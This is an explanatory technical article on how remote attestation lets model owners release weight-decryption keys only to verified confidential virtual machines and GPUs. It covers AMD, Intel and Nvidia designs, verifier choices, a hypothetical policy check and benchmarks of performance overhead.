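# Remote attestation before key release in AI systems

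## How a machine proves what it is running before it receives a key

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which software it is running and on what hardware. The proof is a statement signed with a key that traces back to a secret inside the computer's chip. In AI systems, the distant party usually uses this proof to decide whether to send the computer a secret. A company that has trained a model holds the key that decrypts the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and sends that key to a server only after the server has proved what it is running. A user's device can require the same proof before it sends a prompt.

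Ordinary encryption doesn't protect a model's weights or a user's prompts while the model runs. Weights can be encrypted on disk and prompts can be sent over an encrypted connection, but both must be decrypted for the processor to compute an answer. Anyone who controls the server's operating system or its hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can then normally read them from memory. If the developer rents its servers, this includes the cloud company's administrators and anyone who has stolen their passwords. The developer can normally read users' prompts this way too.

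The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, lists this problem among the standard uses of attestation. Its RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023), describes a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine-learning model from attackers, possibly including the customer who bought the device. A protected environment in the device attests itself to the manufacturer's service, which then releases either the model or a key to decrypt a copy already on the device. Health records, payroll data and prompts fit the same pattern.

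Cryptographic methods can compute on data that no single party can see, but they remain far too slow for large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading system of this kind took about five minutes per token (roughly a word) on a model with 7 billion parameters. Protected hardware slowed inference on an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7%, but its users must trust the hardware and its maker.

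### Trusted execution environments

The protected hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), sometimes called by its older name, "secure enclave." It is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine running on it, designed so that the machine's owner and operating system cannot access its memory. AI services mostly use the larger kind, the confidential virtual machine, which Intel supports as Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD as SEV-SNP.

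A TEE has two defining properties, isolation and remote attestation. Normally, a computer's operating system can inspect every program, and the hypervisor can inspect every operating system. Isolation blocks this access. In SEV-SNP, the design that AMD (2020) describes, the hardware encrypts each virtual machine's memory under a separate key that software cannot read directly, so the hypervisor can read only ciphertext. Encryption alone would still let a hostile hypervisor replace new ciphertext with old, leaving the virtual machine with stale data. SEV-SNP therefore records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory in a table, and the processor refuses writes from anyone else.

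AMD treats the host's BIOS, its hypervisor, its device drivers and all other virtual machines as hostile. The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold, consists of the chip, a small security processor on it with its firmware, and the virtual machine itself. Intel makes similar assumptions for TDX and treats the platform's administrator as untrusted. Both companies also distrust plugged-in devices by default, which matters for AI because a GPU is such a device and needs its own proof. AMD's design does not protect against a hypervisor that refuses to run the virtual machine or an attacker who tampers with the memory bus while the machine is on.

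Isolation is of little use to the owner of a secret without the second property, remote attestation, which lets a party on another machine check signed evidence that ties the isolated environment to its code. Allen and colleagues imagine a user who sends a medical question to what looks like a trustworthy model, while the program at the other end forwards every prompt to an insurance company. Isolation would protect that program as well as it would a trustworthy one, so the user needs to know which program is running before sending anything. The word "attestation" has a looser sense in AI governance, where RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which a hardware signature on a list of hashes does not provide.

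Remote attestation is older than its use in AI. In the 2000s, computer makers began to fit machines with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements of the machine's software but does not hide running programs from the machine's owner. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) added isolation for part of a single program in 2015. AMD extended isolation to whole virtual machines with SEV in 2016 and shipped the stronger SEV-SNP in its server chips from 2021. Nvidia made a confidential mode for its H100 GPU generally available in June 2024.

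### Who does what

RFC 9334 names the parties in any such exchange, regardless of the make of chip. The server being examined is the attester, and it produces what the RFC calls evidence. On the machines described here, the evidence is an attestation report, which states the TEE's measurements and settings and is signed with a key rooted in the hardware. The table shows who fills each role when a developer releases model weights to a rented server.

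| Role | Task | Who plays it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the attestation report | The confidential virtual machine on the rented server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good measurements | Whoever built the approved software, often the developer |
| Verifier | Checks the report against those values | An attestation service |
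| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The developer's key broker, the service that holds the key |

Messages can travel between these parties by two routes. In the background-check model, the server sends its report to the key broker, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. In the passport model, the server sends its report to the verifier first, receives a signed result, and presents that result to one or more relying parties. One organisation may hold several roles, and a developer can run the verifier and key broker on the same machine.

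If the cloud company runs the verifier, the developer's key broker relies on whatever the cloud company's service reports. This brings back much of the trust in the cloud company that the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. Birkholz and colleagues offer a partial remedy in which the relying party can require the verifier to attest itself first.

### The key in the chip and the maker's certificate

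Every chain of checks needs a first link, called the root of trust, that nobody checks in the same way as the others. It is usually a chip together with its maker's certificate, and a verifier accepts it because the maker vouches for it.

On an AMD server, the chain starts with a secret fused into the processor. The chip combines this secret with the version numbers of its security firmware and microcode to derive the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), the private key that signs attestation reports. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), a chip can compute the VCEK for its current version or an earlier one, but not a later one. If a cloud operator reinstalls old firmware with a known hole, the machine can no longer sign with the patched version's key, and a verifier that requires the patched version will reject it.

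A signature on an attestation report proves little unless a trusted party has certified that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes how AMD does this. AMD's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which in turn signs a certificate for the VCEK of a specific chip at a specific firmware version. A verifier that already holds AMD's root certificate can check each certificate in this chain and then the signature on the report. The verifier should also check AMD's published list of revoked certificates.

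Cloud companies can instead use AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives it from a seed that it keeps for each enrolled cloud provider, encrypts it for one specific chip, and lets the provider load it there. The two keys are interchangeable in use, but the VLEK originates outside the chip. Birkholz and colleagues warn that keys generated outside the chip depend on secrecy both where they are generated and along the path they travel, and that each layer of encryption on that path needs a key that must also have been delivered safely.

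Intel's arrangement is more complex. The BIOS of a new server prepares a file about all its processors, including encrypted platform keys, and the operator sends it to Intel. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that the registration service uses this file to recognise genuine processors and issues a certificate for the platform, called the PCK certificate. The key for that certificate then certifies the attestation key that signs reports on the machine.

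### Measuring the firmware and the kernel

Once the machine has a trustworthy signing key, it uses the key to sign measurements of what it is running. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken as the machine loads it. The hash is a short value that changes if even one bit of the software changes.

Each layer of software measures the next before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. A malicious kernel cannot prevent its own measurement, because the bootloader records it before the kernel runs. The kernel must also be unable to erase that record afterwards.

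Registers with a restricted way of writing solve the second problem. Software cannot set such a register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it, which means that the hardware joins the old value to the new measurement and hashes the two together:

r_new = H(r_old || m)

Here H is the hash function, m is the new measurement, and the two bars mean concatenation. The register stays the same size no matter how many components the machine loads, and its final value depends on all of them.

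The toy function r_new = (7r + m) mod 101 shows the behaviour, where r is the register's current value, m is the next measurement, and "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 12, 45 and 30.

- After the firmware: 7 × 0 + 12 = 12.
- After the bootloader: 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, which leaves 28.
- After the kernel: 7 × 28 + 30 = 226, which leaves 24.

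A verifier that knows the three expected measurements can repeat the calculation and check for a final value of 24. If someone alters the bootloader so that its measurement becomes 46, the register ends at 31. If the machine loads the right components but swaps the last two, it ends at 35. The final value therefore depends on the order of the components as well as their content.

The toy example is insecure because anyone can solve the equation backwards. After the altered bootloader, the register holds 29, and an attacker can bring it to 24 by loading a last component whose measurement is 23, since 7 × 29 + 23 is again 226. Real systems use a collision-resistant hash such as SHA-384, for which nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same output. The attacker could still extend the register as often as he liked, but he could not return it to the approved value.

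AMD applies the rule to the virtual machine's starting memory, page by page. For each page, the security processor computes the new digest as the SHA-384 hash of a record containing the old digest, a hash of the page's contents, the page's type and permissions, and the address at which the virtual machine will see it. An attacker who moved an approved page to a different address would therefore change the digest. For a few page types, including one AMD calls "unmeasured", the record has zero in place of the contents hash, so the approved software must not rely on what the hypervisor has put in those pages.

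The starting image usually holds boot firmware, and developers can make the same digest cover the kernel. For the older SEV, the documentation for QEMU, a widely used open-source program for running virtual machines, describes a launch digest that covers the firmware and hashes of the kernel. The firmware can then refuse a kernel that does not match. AMD warns against putting secrets in the starting image, because it arrives unencrypted and the hypervisor can read it. A confidential virtual machine therefore starts without secrets and has to request its keys once it is running.

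### How AMD and Intel machines sign the report

On an AMD server, the virtual machine requests a report from the security processor. The request passes through the hypervisor, which can delay it but cannot read or alter it. The virtual machine and the security processor encrypt their messages with keys that the security processor placed in the virtual machine's memory at launch. The security processor's firmware assembles the report and signs it with the VCEK or the VLEK.

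Besides the launch measurement, the report contains the firmware versions, a chip identifier, and the policy under which the virtual machine runs. If the policy's debugging bit is set, the hypervisor can have the firmware decrypt the virtual machine's memory. A verifier that checked only the measurement would therefore approve a machine that runs the right software but lets the host read its memory. The operator can also configure the chip not to sign reports. The firmware then writes zeros in place of the signature, and a careful verifier rejects the report.

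An Intel TDX virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain, requests a report of its measurements from the hardware. The report carries a code that only the same physical machine can check, so the virtual machine passes it to the Quoting Enclave, a small SGX program on the same host. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, the enclave verifies the code and then signs the report with its certified attestation key so that outsiders can check it. Intel calls the signed version a quote. Because the signer is an SGX enclave, every TDX server that attests this way also depends on SGX, an older technology.

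### Checking the report and releasing the key

The verifier now has a signed report and the maker's certificates. In the usual checks Intel lists, the verifier confirms that the signature leads back to Intel's root certificate, that every component of the trusted computing base is at an acceptable version, and that the measurements are the expected ones. It also inspects a field that the virtual machine filled in itself. Intel's revocation lists and version tables expire after 30 days, and Intel requires operators to cache them in production, so a verifier that relies on its cache can have information about broken components that is up to a month old.

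Someone has to supply the expected measurements, which are called reference values. Birkholz and colleagues allow a policy to accept any value from an approved set, or any version number within a range, so a developer can update software without locking out servers that still run the previous release. In early 2026, no finished standard governed how to publish reference values, and the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed the proposed format as a draft.

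If the report passes, the key broker applies its key-release policy, the list of conditions a report must meet before the broker hands over the key. By default, the broker withholds the key. A policy that requires only a genuine chip and the right software may be too permissive, since an attacker can buy a genuine chip, install the right software and attack the hardware at leisure. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a company that admits every healthy laptop of a given brand to its network, and so admits laptops that belong to other people. For a valuable model, the broker can use the identifier in the report to release the key only to chips on its own list.

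An operator could still cheat by saving the report from a machine that passed the checks last month and presenting it today on behalf of a machine running something else. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, with each request, and the attester must put it in the report before signing. A validly signed report containing that nonce shows that the chip signed it after the verifier sent the number. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* includes a random nonce in its procedure for customers.

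A signed timestamp would serve the same purpose as a nonce, but many TEEs lack a trusted clock because the host controls the time. A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not when the measurements were taken. A machine may have measured its kernel at boot, weeks before the verifier requested a report, and the new report will contain that old value.

### Encrypting the secret to the attested machine

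Even if the report is valid and fresh, the key broker cannot send the key back unencrypted, because the host operator relays all the messages and could read it. The broker must encrypt the key so that only the attested virtual machine can decrypt it.

The virtual machine provides one by generating a pair of keys inside its protected memory. It keeps the private key there and publishes the public key. Then it hashes the public key, usually together with the nonce, and asks for a report that includes the result:

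d = H(nonce || public key)

AMD's report reserves a 64-byte field for data that the firmware copies in without interpreting. *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, documentation from the confidential computing software company Edgeless Systems, describes the field as holding a digest of the relying party's nonce and the public key for the encrypted connection. The report's signature therefore covers both the measurements and the public key. This link between a report and a key or connection is called the binding.

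The broker receives the report and the public key, computes d itself, and compares the result with the value in the report. If they match, it encrypts the secret to that public key and sends it through the untrusted host. The secret can be decrypted only with the private key, which has never left the TEE. AMD gives a disk decryption key as an example of such a secret. A model's decryption key can be delivered the same way, while the encrypted weights, which may run to hundreds of gigabytes, can stay on ordinary storage.

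If the host operator replaces the public key with his own, the hash in the report no longer matches. Newer versions of the AMD firmware let him request a report on the virtual machine himself, but the firmware fills the 64 bytes with zeros and marks the report as requested by the host, so he cannot attach his key that way. If he starts a modified copy of the software that leaks its private key, the copy has a different measurement. If he starts a second, faithful copy, the broker may well send it the secret, but he will have no more access to that copy than to the first.

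### What a valid report establishes

A valid report shows only that someone with this attestation key, which the chip maker has certified, signed these measurements together with this data. The relying party needs a further premise to conclude anything else.

The most important gap in attestation is that a measurement identifies a program without showing what it does. A chip will sign the hash of an inference server that logs every prompt for its operator, just as it will sign the hash of one that doesn't. Someone must have examined the source code, built it, and confirmed that it produces the measurement in the attestation report. Users who cannot do this themselves depend on others who can, so some services publish their approved software in public, append-only logs. Software that passes this review may still have a flaw, and an attacker who exploits it after the program loads can take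 over the program in memory without changing the measurements taken at launch.

Attestation also assumes that the attestation key is still secret. Anyone who copies the key can sign any measurements they like, and researchers have forged reports this way. The key is easier to steal with physical access to the server, so the server's location matters, but the report does not show it. Allen and colleagues point out that customers must trust the cloud company to guard the hardware, and they cite recent work that ties a virtual machine's report to evidence that its host is a registered machine in a secured data centre.

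Attestation relies on the chip's manufacturer, which outsiders cannot fully check. Allen and colleagues note that nothing in the protocol would stop a manufacturer working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for an environment that offers no protection. Such a forgery would not by itself expose the contents of TEEs already running, but a key broker that accepted it would encrypt the model's key to a machine the agency could read.

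## Releasing model weights to an Nvidia server

A company that licenses its model to others has usually had to either run the model on its own servers, which requires customers to send it their data, or give customers the weights, which it then can't stop anyone from copying. Nvidia's *Introduction* describes a reference design, or blueprint, in which the model owner instead sends encrypted weights to a server that the customer controls. A key broker releases the decryption key only after that server has attested itself. Nvidia last updated the design in June 2026. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI already use the underlying technology to protect model weights on customers' premises.

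Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* distinguishes the parties by what each may see and control. The platform operator controls the host machine, its firmware and its network. The model owner relies on the operator to start the virtual machine correctly and keep it running, but does not trust the operator with readable weights, keys or memory. The customer decides which data enter the service and what the service may log, and the model owner has no access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs. A separate key-release authority keeps the reference values and enforces the key-release policy.

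### From the guest image to the first request

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has nine steps.

1. The model owner builds and signs the guest image, from which the confidential virtual machine will start. It encrypts the weights, writes the key-release policy, and loads the keys and the policy into a key-management system on the customer's premises.
2. The platform operator configures the firmware, the host's operating system and the launch software. It assigns GPUs to the virtual machine and switches them to confidential mode.
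3. The operator launches the virtual machine from the owner's image. The launch software refuses to start it if a required setting is missing, and the machine records its measurements as it boots.
4. The verifier sends a fresh nonce. A program in the guest image, the attestation client, collects the CPU report, the GPU report and the guest's measurements, all bound to that nonce.
5. The verifier compares this evidence with the reference values and the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or guest software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and any GPU in an unapproved state.
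6. The key broker, which is part of the key-management system, checks the requester's identity and the verifier's result.
7. The key broker sends the model key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
8. The inference server, the program that runs the model, reads the decrypted weights inside protected memory.
9. The service starts to accept approved HTTPS requests.

Most of the owner's work is preparing the guest image. According to Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains only the inference server, the attestation client, the startup logic, the GPU libraries and a few supporting functions. The owner disables remote login because anyone who logged in could read the weights from inside the isolated environment. Even a routine security patch to the kernel, a driver or the inference server changes the measurements and stops key release until someone records and approves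 the new values. The owner can include the weights in the image as encrypted files, keep them on encrypted storage, or have the machine download them after it boots.

Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested version on Dell servers, each with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The security company Fortanix supplies both the verifier and the key manager, though other suppliers could provide them. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* has operators test a new installation with a dummy key first. They then introduce faults, including an unapproved image, a changed number of virtual CPUs and an expired certificate, and confirm each time that no key arrives.

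The key manager sits on the premises of the customer, from whom the model owner wants to hide the weights. Nvidia says the design does not stop a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. It recommends that the model owner control the policy for the model's key and that the customer handle infrastructure and availability. If the customer's staff could edit that policy, they could approve an image that copies the weights out.

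The design also does not cover side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar traces), physical attacks, or flaws in the inference code. Leaving out physical attacks matters more here than in a large cloud, because the customer may have the server in its own building. The customer is also at risk, because a malicious guest image could log the customer's prompts. For sensitive uses, Nvidia suggests a source review, an outside audit, or a build that others can reproduce.

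### What the GPU signs

A GPU needs its own root of trust because the CPU's signed attestation does not cover it. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture and states that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU boots only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that its hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset.

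The GPU's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine. At startup it opens a session with the GPU's firmware through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets the two sides derive a shared secret key that an eavesdropper cannot learn from their messages. The GPU also produces a signed attestation report with measurements of the firmware stored on the card (the VBIOS), the chip's fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU.

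Nvidia publishes the reference values for these measurements as reference integrity manifests, signed files that each cover a particular version of the driver or the VBIOS. The IETF describes a public Nvidia service that provides them. The verifier checks that Nvidia signed both manifests and that their versions match those the GPU reports. It then compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results as separate fields, including the nonce, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is enabled, so a policy can set a condition on each.

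Genuine firmware does not protect anything unless the GPU is also in confidential mode. This mode disables the GPU's hardware debugging port, limits the server's management controller to anonymous readings of the card's health, and turns off the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a developer-tools mode that keeps all the encryption but turns the counters back on, so a verifier that checked only the firmware could approve a GPU that an engineer had set up for profiling.

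Data must also stay protected as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. By default, a GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory. The driver therefore encrypts data and places the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it in its own protected memory. The cipher, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, adds a tag that exposes any change to the data. Each side also keeps its own message counter, so a message that someone records and resends will fail to decrypt.

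Large models usually need several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic, but older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, do not, even when eight of them serve one confidential virtual machine.

Outsiders can check only part of this system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of its elements are either embedded in the GPU or available only as compiled programs. Nvidia has published the source of its kernel modules and attestation tools, but matching a firmware hash to Nvidia's manifest usually shows only that Nvidia approved the firmware.

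### Why the key broker needs both reports

A CPU report covers the virtual machine but not the devices attached to it. The operator chooses which GPU to attach and could pick one with confidential mode switched off or with old, vulnerable firmware. The report could look the same as it would with a secure GPU. A key broker that relied on the CPU report alone would release the key, and the virtual machine might then copy the decrypted weights to a GPU whose memory the operator could read.

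A GPU report covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver, which runs on the CPU and handles the weights before the GPU receives them. An operator could attach a genuine GPU to an ordinary virtual machine with a driver modified to save a copy of the weights, and the GPU would still pass every check. Intel therefore calls GPU-only attestation incomplete and prefers composite attestation, which checks the CPU and GPU reports as one unit.

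The verifier must also confirm that both reports come from the same machine. Otherwise an operator could pair a CPU report from one server with a GPU report from another. A shared nonce alone does not prevent this, because the operator can forward it to both servers. The approved guest software links the two reports. It includes the GPU driver and an attestation client, which collects the report from the GPU that the driver is using. The CPU report includes a measurement of this software, which changes if the operator alters the client to accept a report from elsewhere. Because the link depends on the CPU report, an attacker with a stolen CPU attestation key can break it.

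The IETF draft *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), written by Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, defines a common format for attestation results from TDX virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each result covers only the GPUs present at the time of the check, so the host must block any GPU that someone plugs in later. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. A model split across several GPUs, as most of the largest are, would break that assumption.

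### Census's test on Google Cloud

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm Census tried to build the whole chain on an early-access Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and an H100 GPU. Intel's composite attestation service did not work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems, so Census's engineers joined the processor's and GPU's proofs by hand.

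The client first obtained and checked a TDX report bound to its own nonce and to the virtual machine's certificate. It then opened an encrypted connection, accepting only that certificate. The client received the GPU's attestation result over this connection, so the result came from the virtual machine described in the TDX report. The client uploaded its workload only after receiving this result.

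In this arrangement, the virtual machine generated the nonce for the GPU. The client could trust that the GPU report was fresh only if it trusted the software that generated the nonce, and that trust again depended on the CPU report. In Nvidia's design, the verifier instead issues one nonce for all the evidence.

The basic attestation steps worked, but Census could reproduce only some of the measurements. It rebuilt Intel's Quoting Enclave and obtained the expected hash. It could not do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines, because Intel offered no way for outsiders to rebuild it. Google provided a tool for checking the measurement of the virtual machine's initial firmware but did not release the source code. A customer could confirm that the machine ran Google's firmware but could not inspect what the firmware did.

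Intel itself could sign a false report that passes every check, because its certification service can derive the private key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. Census considers this unlikely to happen. It found a more practical problem, a bug in Intel Trust Authority, the Intel service that checks a report and returns a signed token. Census described the bug as non-malicious and reported it to Intel. It advises customers to compare the token with the original report, since otherwise they are trusting the service rather than the hardware.

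Running the machine caused smaller problems. A GPU driver newer than the one in Nvidia's guide crashed the virtual machine's kernel. After each reboot, the virtual machine also had to mark the GPU as "ready" before the GPU would run anything. Nvidia uses this setting to track whether the system has passed attestation, but the setting does not appear in the attestation report, Census noted, so a remote key broker cannot rely on it.

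Census also compared a key broker with having the virtual machine generate its own disk key and use a virtual TPM to seal that key to the machine's measurements. The second approach needs no network connection, but nobody outside the machine can later withhold the key. A model owner who wants to end a customer's access needs the broker, which can refuse to release the key the next time the machine starts.

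### Choosing the verifier

The model owner must trust the makers of the CPU and the GPU, whichever verifier it uses. The choice of verifier determines who else the owner must trust.

| Verifier | What it does | Whom the owner trusts besides the chip makers' hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Remote Attestation Service | Compares GPU evidence with Nvidia's manifests and returns a signed result | Nvidia, as operator of an online service |
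| Intel Trust Authority | Checks the CPU report, and can check GPUs with it | Intel, as operator of an online service |
| The cloud's own service | Checks virtual machines on that cloud | The cloud company |
| A partner such as Fortanix | Checks both reports and can manage the keys | The partner, and whoever administers its software |
| The owner's own verifier | Checks the raw reports against the makers' certificates and reference values | Its own staff and software |

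In *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, Nvidia labels its own service the most secure option. The model owner already depends on Nvidia for the GPU's key and reference values, so using the service doesn't require trusting another company. However, the owner must also trust Nvidia's servers to return truthful results. The service also reduces privacy because Nvidia collects the IP addresses and unique identities of the GPUs it checks. The owner can instead check the evidence locally, but still needs Nvidia's signed manifests and up-to-date revocation data. Nvidia offers software that caches both.

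An owner who uses a cloud company's verifier has to trust that company again, so this option suits only owners who mainly worry about outside intruders. The verifier may also not support the server's hardware. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, Google's own verification service works only on AMD SEV machines, so it would not have worked on the Intel server that Census tested.

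The AI company Cohere uses two of these arrangements in one product, which runs its models in confidential virtual machines and lets customers check those machines before sending prompts. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that on AMD machines, a program on the customer's own computers checks the CPU report and sends only the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service, which is the only outside verifier. On Intel TDX machines, Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The customer can ask Intel for proof that the services behind a token ran unmodified code in SGX enclaves. This proof protects against a rogue administrator of the service, but it also depends on Intel's chips.

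A model owner who distrusts the server's operator can minimize the number of parties it has to trust by running its own verifier. The owner must then keep certificates, revocation lists and reference values up to date, and a mistake there could let a vulnerable machine pass attestation.

### Confidential Containers

Many organisations use Kubernetes to run software across a group of machines. Programs run in containers, which Kubernetes schedules in small groups called pods. Containers on one machine normally share the host's kernel, so the host can inspect them. Nvidia has published a second reference design for Confidential Containers, an open-source project that instead starts each pod in its own small confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that existing applications can run this way without being rewritten.

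The flow in this version of Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has twelve steps. It begins differently but also ends with a key entering protected memory. The model owner builds and signs only the container image, and the confidential-computing software provider supplies the guest system around it. Kubernetes then chooses a suitable machine and starts the pod there. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks the image inside its encrypted memory, so the host never handles a readable copy. The evidence must cover both the guest and the workload, which raises the problem of measuring individual programs.

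When the workload needs the model key, a component inside the pod called the Confidential Data Hub requests it from the key broker. The Attestation Agent then obtains a nonce and gathers the CPU and GPU reports. The key broker passes this evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with reference values and can forward parts of it to Nvidia's or Intel's verifier. If the evidence passes, the agent receives a token and exchanges it for the key. Trustee, the open-source version of the broker, uses Nvidia's own service to evaluate the GPU evidence by default, so an owner who installs Trustee to avoid relying on outside verifiers must change that setting.

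Kubernetes adds a risk that the single virtual machine does not have. Its administrators can normally send commands into a running container, for example to open a shell, and here they work for the untrusted operator. The guest therefore enforces a runtime policy that lists the allowed commands. The verifier checks this policy along with the rest of the evidence, because an operator who could replace the policy could order the container to hand over the weights. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists tests that must fail, including a modified guest image, an attempt to open a shell, and a pod started outside the confidential runtime.

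In Nvidia's flow, the software provider and the platform operator register the reference values together, although the model owner distrusts the operator. If the operator could add a value alone, it could get its own image approved. The owner therefore needs to review the list of values or control the service that holds it.

### A request that fails one condition

In a hypothetical example, a server has an AMD processor and one GPU, and the key-release policy has seven conditions drawn from the checks above. An engineer has left debugging enabled after profiling the GPU.

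| | Condition | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMD's certificates confirm the CPU report, which is bound to this request's nonce | Yes |
| 2 | The guest's measurement matches the approved image | Yes |
| 3 | Debugging of the virtual machine is off | Yes |
| 4 | Nvidia's certificates confirm the GPU report, which contains this request's nonce | Yes |
| 5 | The GPU's firmware measurements match Nvidia's signed manifests | Yes |
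| 6 | The GPU is in confidential mode | Yes |
| 7 | Debugging of the GPU is off | No |

Write 1 for a condition that the request meets and 0 for one that it fails. The policy releases the key only if the product of all seven is 1:

1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0

The verifier denies the request because one of the seven conditions failed, even though the other six passed. The denial reports the GPU's state, and the key broker does not release the key. The virtual machine may still be running, but it holds only encrypted weights, and the inference service does not start.

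The operator cannot fix the request by changing the debugging field in the GPU report, because the signature would no longer match. A report from last week, when debugging was off, would contain the wrong nonce. He also cannot substitute a report from another GPU, because the approved attestation client reads only the GPU attached to its own machine, and a modified client would fail condition 2. He has to reset the GPU with debugging off and attest again with a new nonce.

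On a server with several GPUs, the policy must hold for every GPU. Nvidia's *Configuring attestation* describes how customers can write the rules in Rego, a policy language. The policy receives a list with one entry per device. The example has 3 conditions for the virtual machine and 4 for each GPU, so a server with eight GPUs must pass 3 + 4 × 8 = 35 checks. If one GPU has debugging enabled, the request passes 34 checks but gets no key. A rule that mistakenly required only one or more GPUs to have debugging off would approve the same server.

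### What the protection costs on Blackwell GPUs

Attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests, although some systems repeat the check after releasing the key. The runtime overhead comes mainly from encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPUs and among the GPUs.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai measured this performance overhead on a server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same hardware and model files. Nvidia ran its own tests on the newer B300.

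| Model and workload | GPU | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers | 8 × B200 | about 3% |
| The same workload | 4 × B200 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024-token prompts, 256-token answers | 8 × B200 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, unpatched software | 1 × B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 1,024-token prompts, 256-token answers | 1 × B200 | under 1% |
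| Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024-token prompts and answers | B300 (Nvidia's test) | 2.0–7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers | B300 (Nvidia's test) | 1.0–3.6% |

The largest losses came from software that had not been adapted to confidential mode. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it must cross an encrypted channel. The serving program vLLM sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, Asad and Grunseid measured an increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step, close to that estimate, and throughput fell by a third. Bundling the commands into a CUDA graph removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test without a serving program, bundling cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

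The loss on Qwen3-8B had a related cause. A serving program normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the unpatched SGLang serving program had to wait for the copy to finish, which left the GPU idle. A patch that moves the copy to a separate worker largely removed the loss in the test with Qwen2.5-72B.

Software changes cannot remove the performance loss from encrypting NVLink traffic, which depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. They exchange most of it while processing the prompt, so a longer answer spreads the delay over more tokens. The loss also depends on how the model is divided among the GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers across GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. With Qwen3.5-397B, whose attention layers they did not split, the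 loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Both tests used short answers and switched off some optimisations, so the trends are more informative than the exact percentages.

Nvidia describes performance with protection on as "nearly identical", and its results support this for long prompts. With short prompts and 128 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 7.5%, so an operator would need about 8% more GPU capacity to serve the same load. Nvidia's test used software already patched for confidential mode. If an owner's customers run an older version, they could see losses closer to those that Asad and Grunseid measured without patches.

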